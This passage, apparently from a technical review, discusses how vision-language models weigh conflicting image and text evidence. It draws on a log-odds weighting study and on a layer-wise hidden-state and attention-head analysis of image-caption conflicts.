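In a conflict test, a model may follow the text because it favours text in general or because the text is clearer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a text passage that supported different answers, and measured the preference as log-odds:

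$$s_J = \log \frac{P(\text{text answer})}{P(\text{image answer})}$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the answer in the passage. They measured the same log-odds with only the passage, with only the image and with neither. Subtracting the value with neither, $\pi_0$, from the other two gives the evidence in the text, $e_T$, and in the image, $e_V$. They then fitted one weight per modality:

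$$s_J \approx \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Suppose $\pi_0$ is zero, the text pushes the log-odds up by 4, and the image pushes them down by 2. If the model gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the image a weight of 1, the log-odds are 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the model follows the text even though it gives the image more weight.

Barua and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. They fitted the weights on inputs with at most one damaged modality, then used them to predict the preferences when both were damaged. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident modality did much worse. The table shows the result for Qwen3.5-4B with undamaged inputs.

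| Questions about | Text evidence relative to image evidence | Text weight relative to image weight | Text contribution relative to image contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

The model gave the image more weight than the text in all three sets. It still leaned towards the text on real-world scenes, where the passages supplied almost three times as much evidence as the images. The passages had an advantage because they state an answer outright, while the model has to work one out from the image.

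This complicates any comparison with attention, because a text share of 70% could correspond to the evidence, the weight or their product, and these may not all favor the same input. Barua and colleagues did not measure attention, so their results don't show which of them it would follow, if any. Their distinction also offers another explanation for the late-layer textual override that Li and colleagues describe, which is that a false description in plain words may be stronger evidence than the photograph.

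Adding an interaction term to the formula barely improved the fit, which seems to contradict the large interaction in the dermatology cases. But the tasks differ, because each passage and each image in the conflict test supports a complete answer by itself, while a diagnosis may require both the photograph and the patient's history. The question was also present in every condition, and only the passage counted as text. A question asked without a passage, such as "What colour is the car?", therefore provides no text evidence of this kind to weigh against the image.

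### Finding the layer behind the answer

These tests don't show where in the network the reliance occurs. If recolouring a car changes the answer, information about the colour may have reached the last position directly at layer 28 or through the question tokens at layer 10. Even if an input test agreed closely with last-layer attention, that would not single out the last layer, because attention at layer 15 might agree just as well. A fair test would compare the share of attention on the image at every layer with the change in the answer, across many questions.

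Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) made a similar comparison in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, using last-layer hidden states instead of attention. They paired photographs with false captions, such as a photo of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models either what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL made the opposite mistake on two sets of small images.

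They sorted the hidden states into clusters and measured whether these matched the objects in the photographs or the objects in the captions. At the last layer, the better the clusters matched the requested modality relative to the other one, the more accurate the answers were, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and question types. This agreement is much closer than in any of the attention comparisons above, but it is partly explained by how the model produces answers. The model computes its answer from the last position's final hidden state, so inputs that lead to the answer "cat" should have similar states there, whatever made the model choose that answer.

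Hua and colleagues tested what influences the choice between image and caption by multiplying the output of single attention heads at the last position. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, amplifying a head at layer 19 made the model report the image more often, and amplifying one at layer 13 made it report the caption more often. Amplifying a head at layer 11 favoured whichever modality the question asked about, and also improved answers on most of the other datasets. The tests on other datasets multiplied head outputs by 10, far outside the normal range, so they show what these heads can do rather than how much they contribute in an ordinary run.
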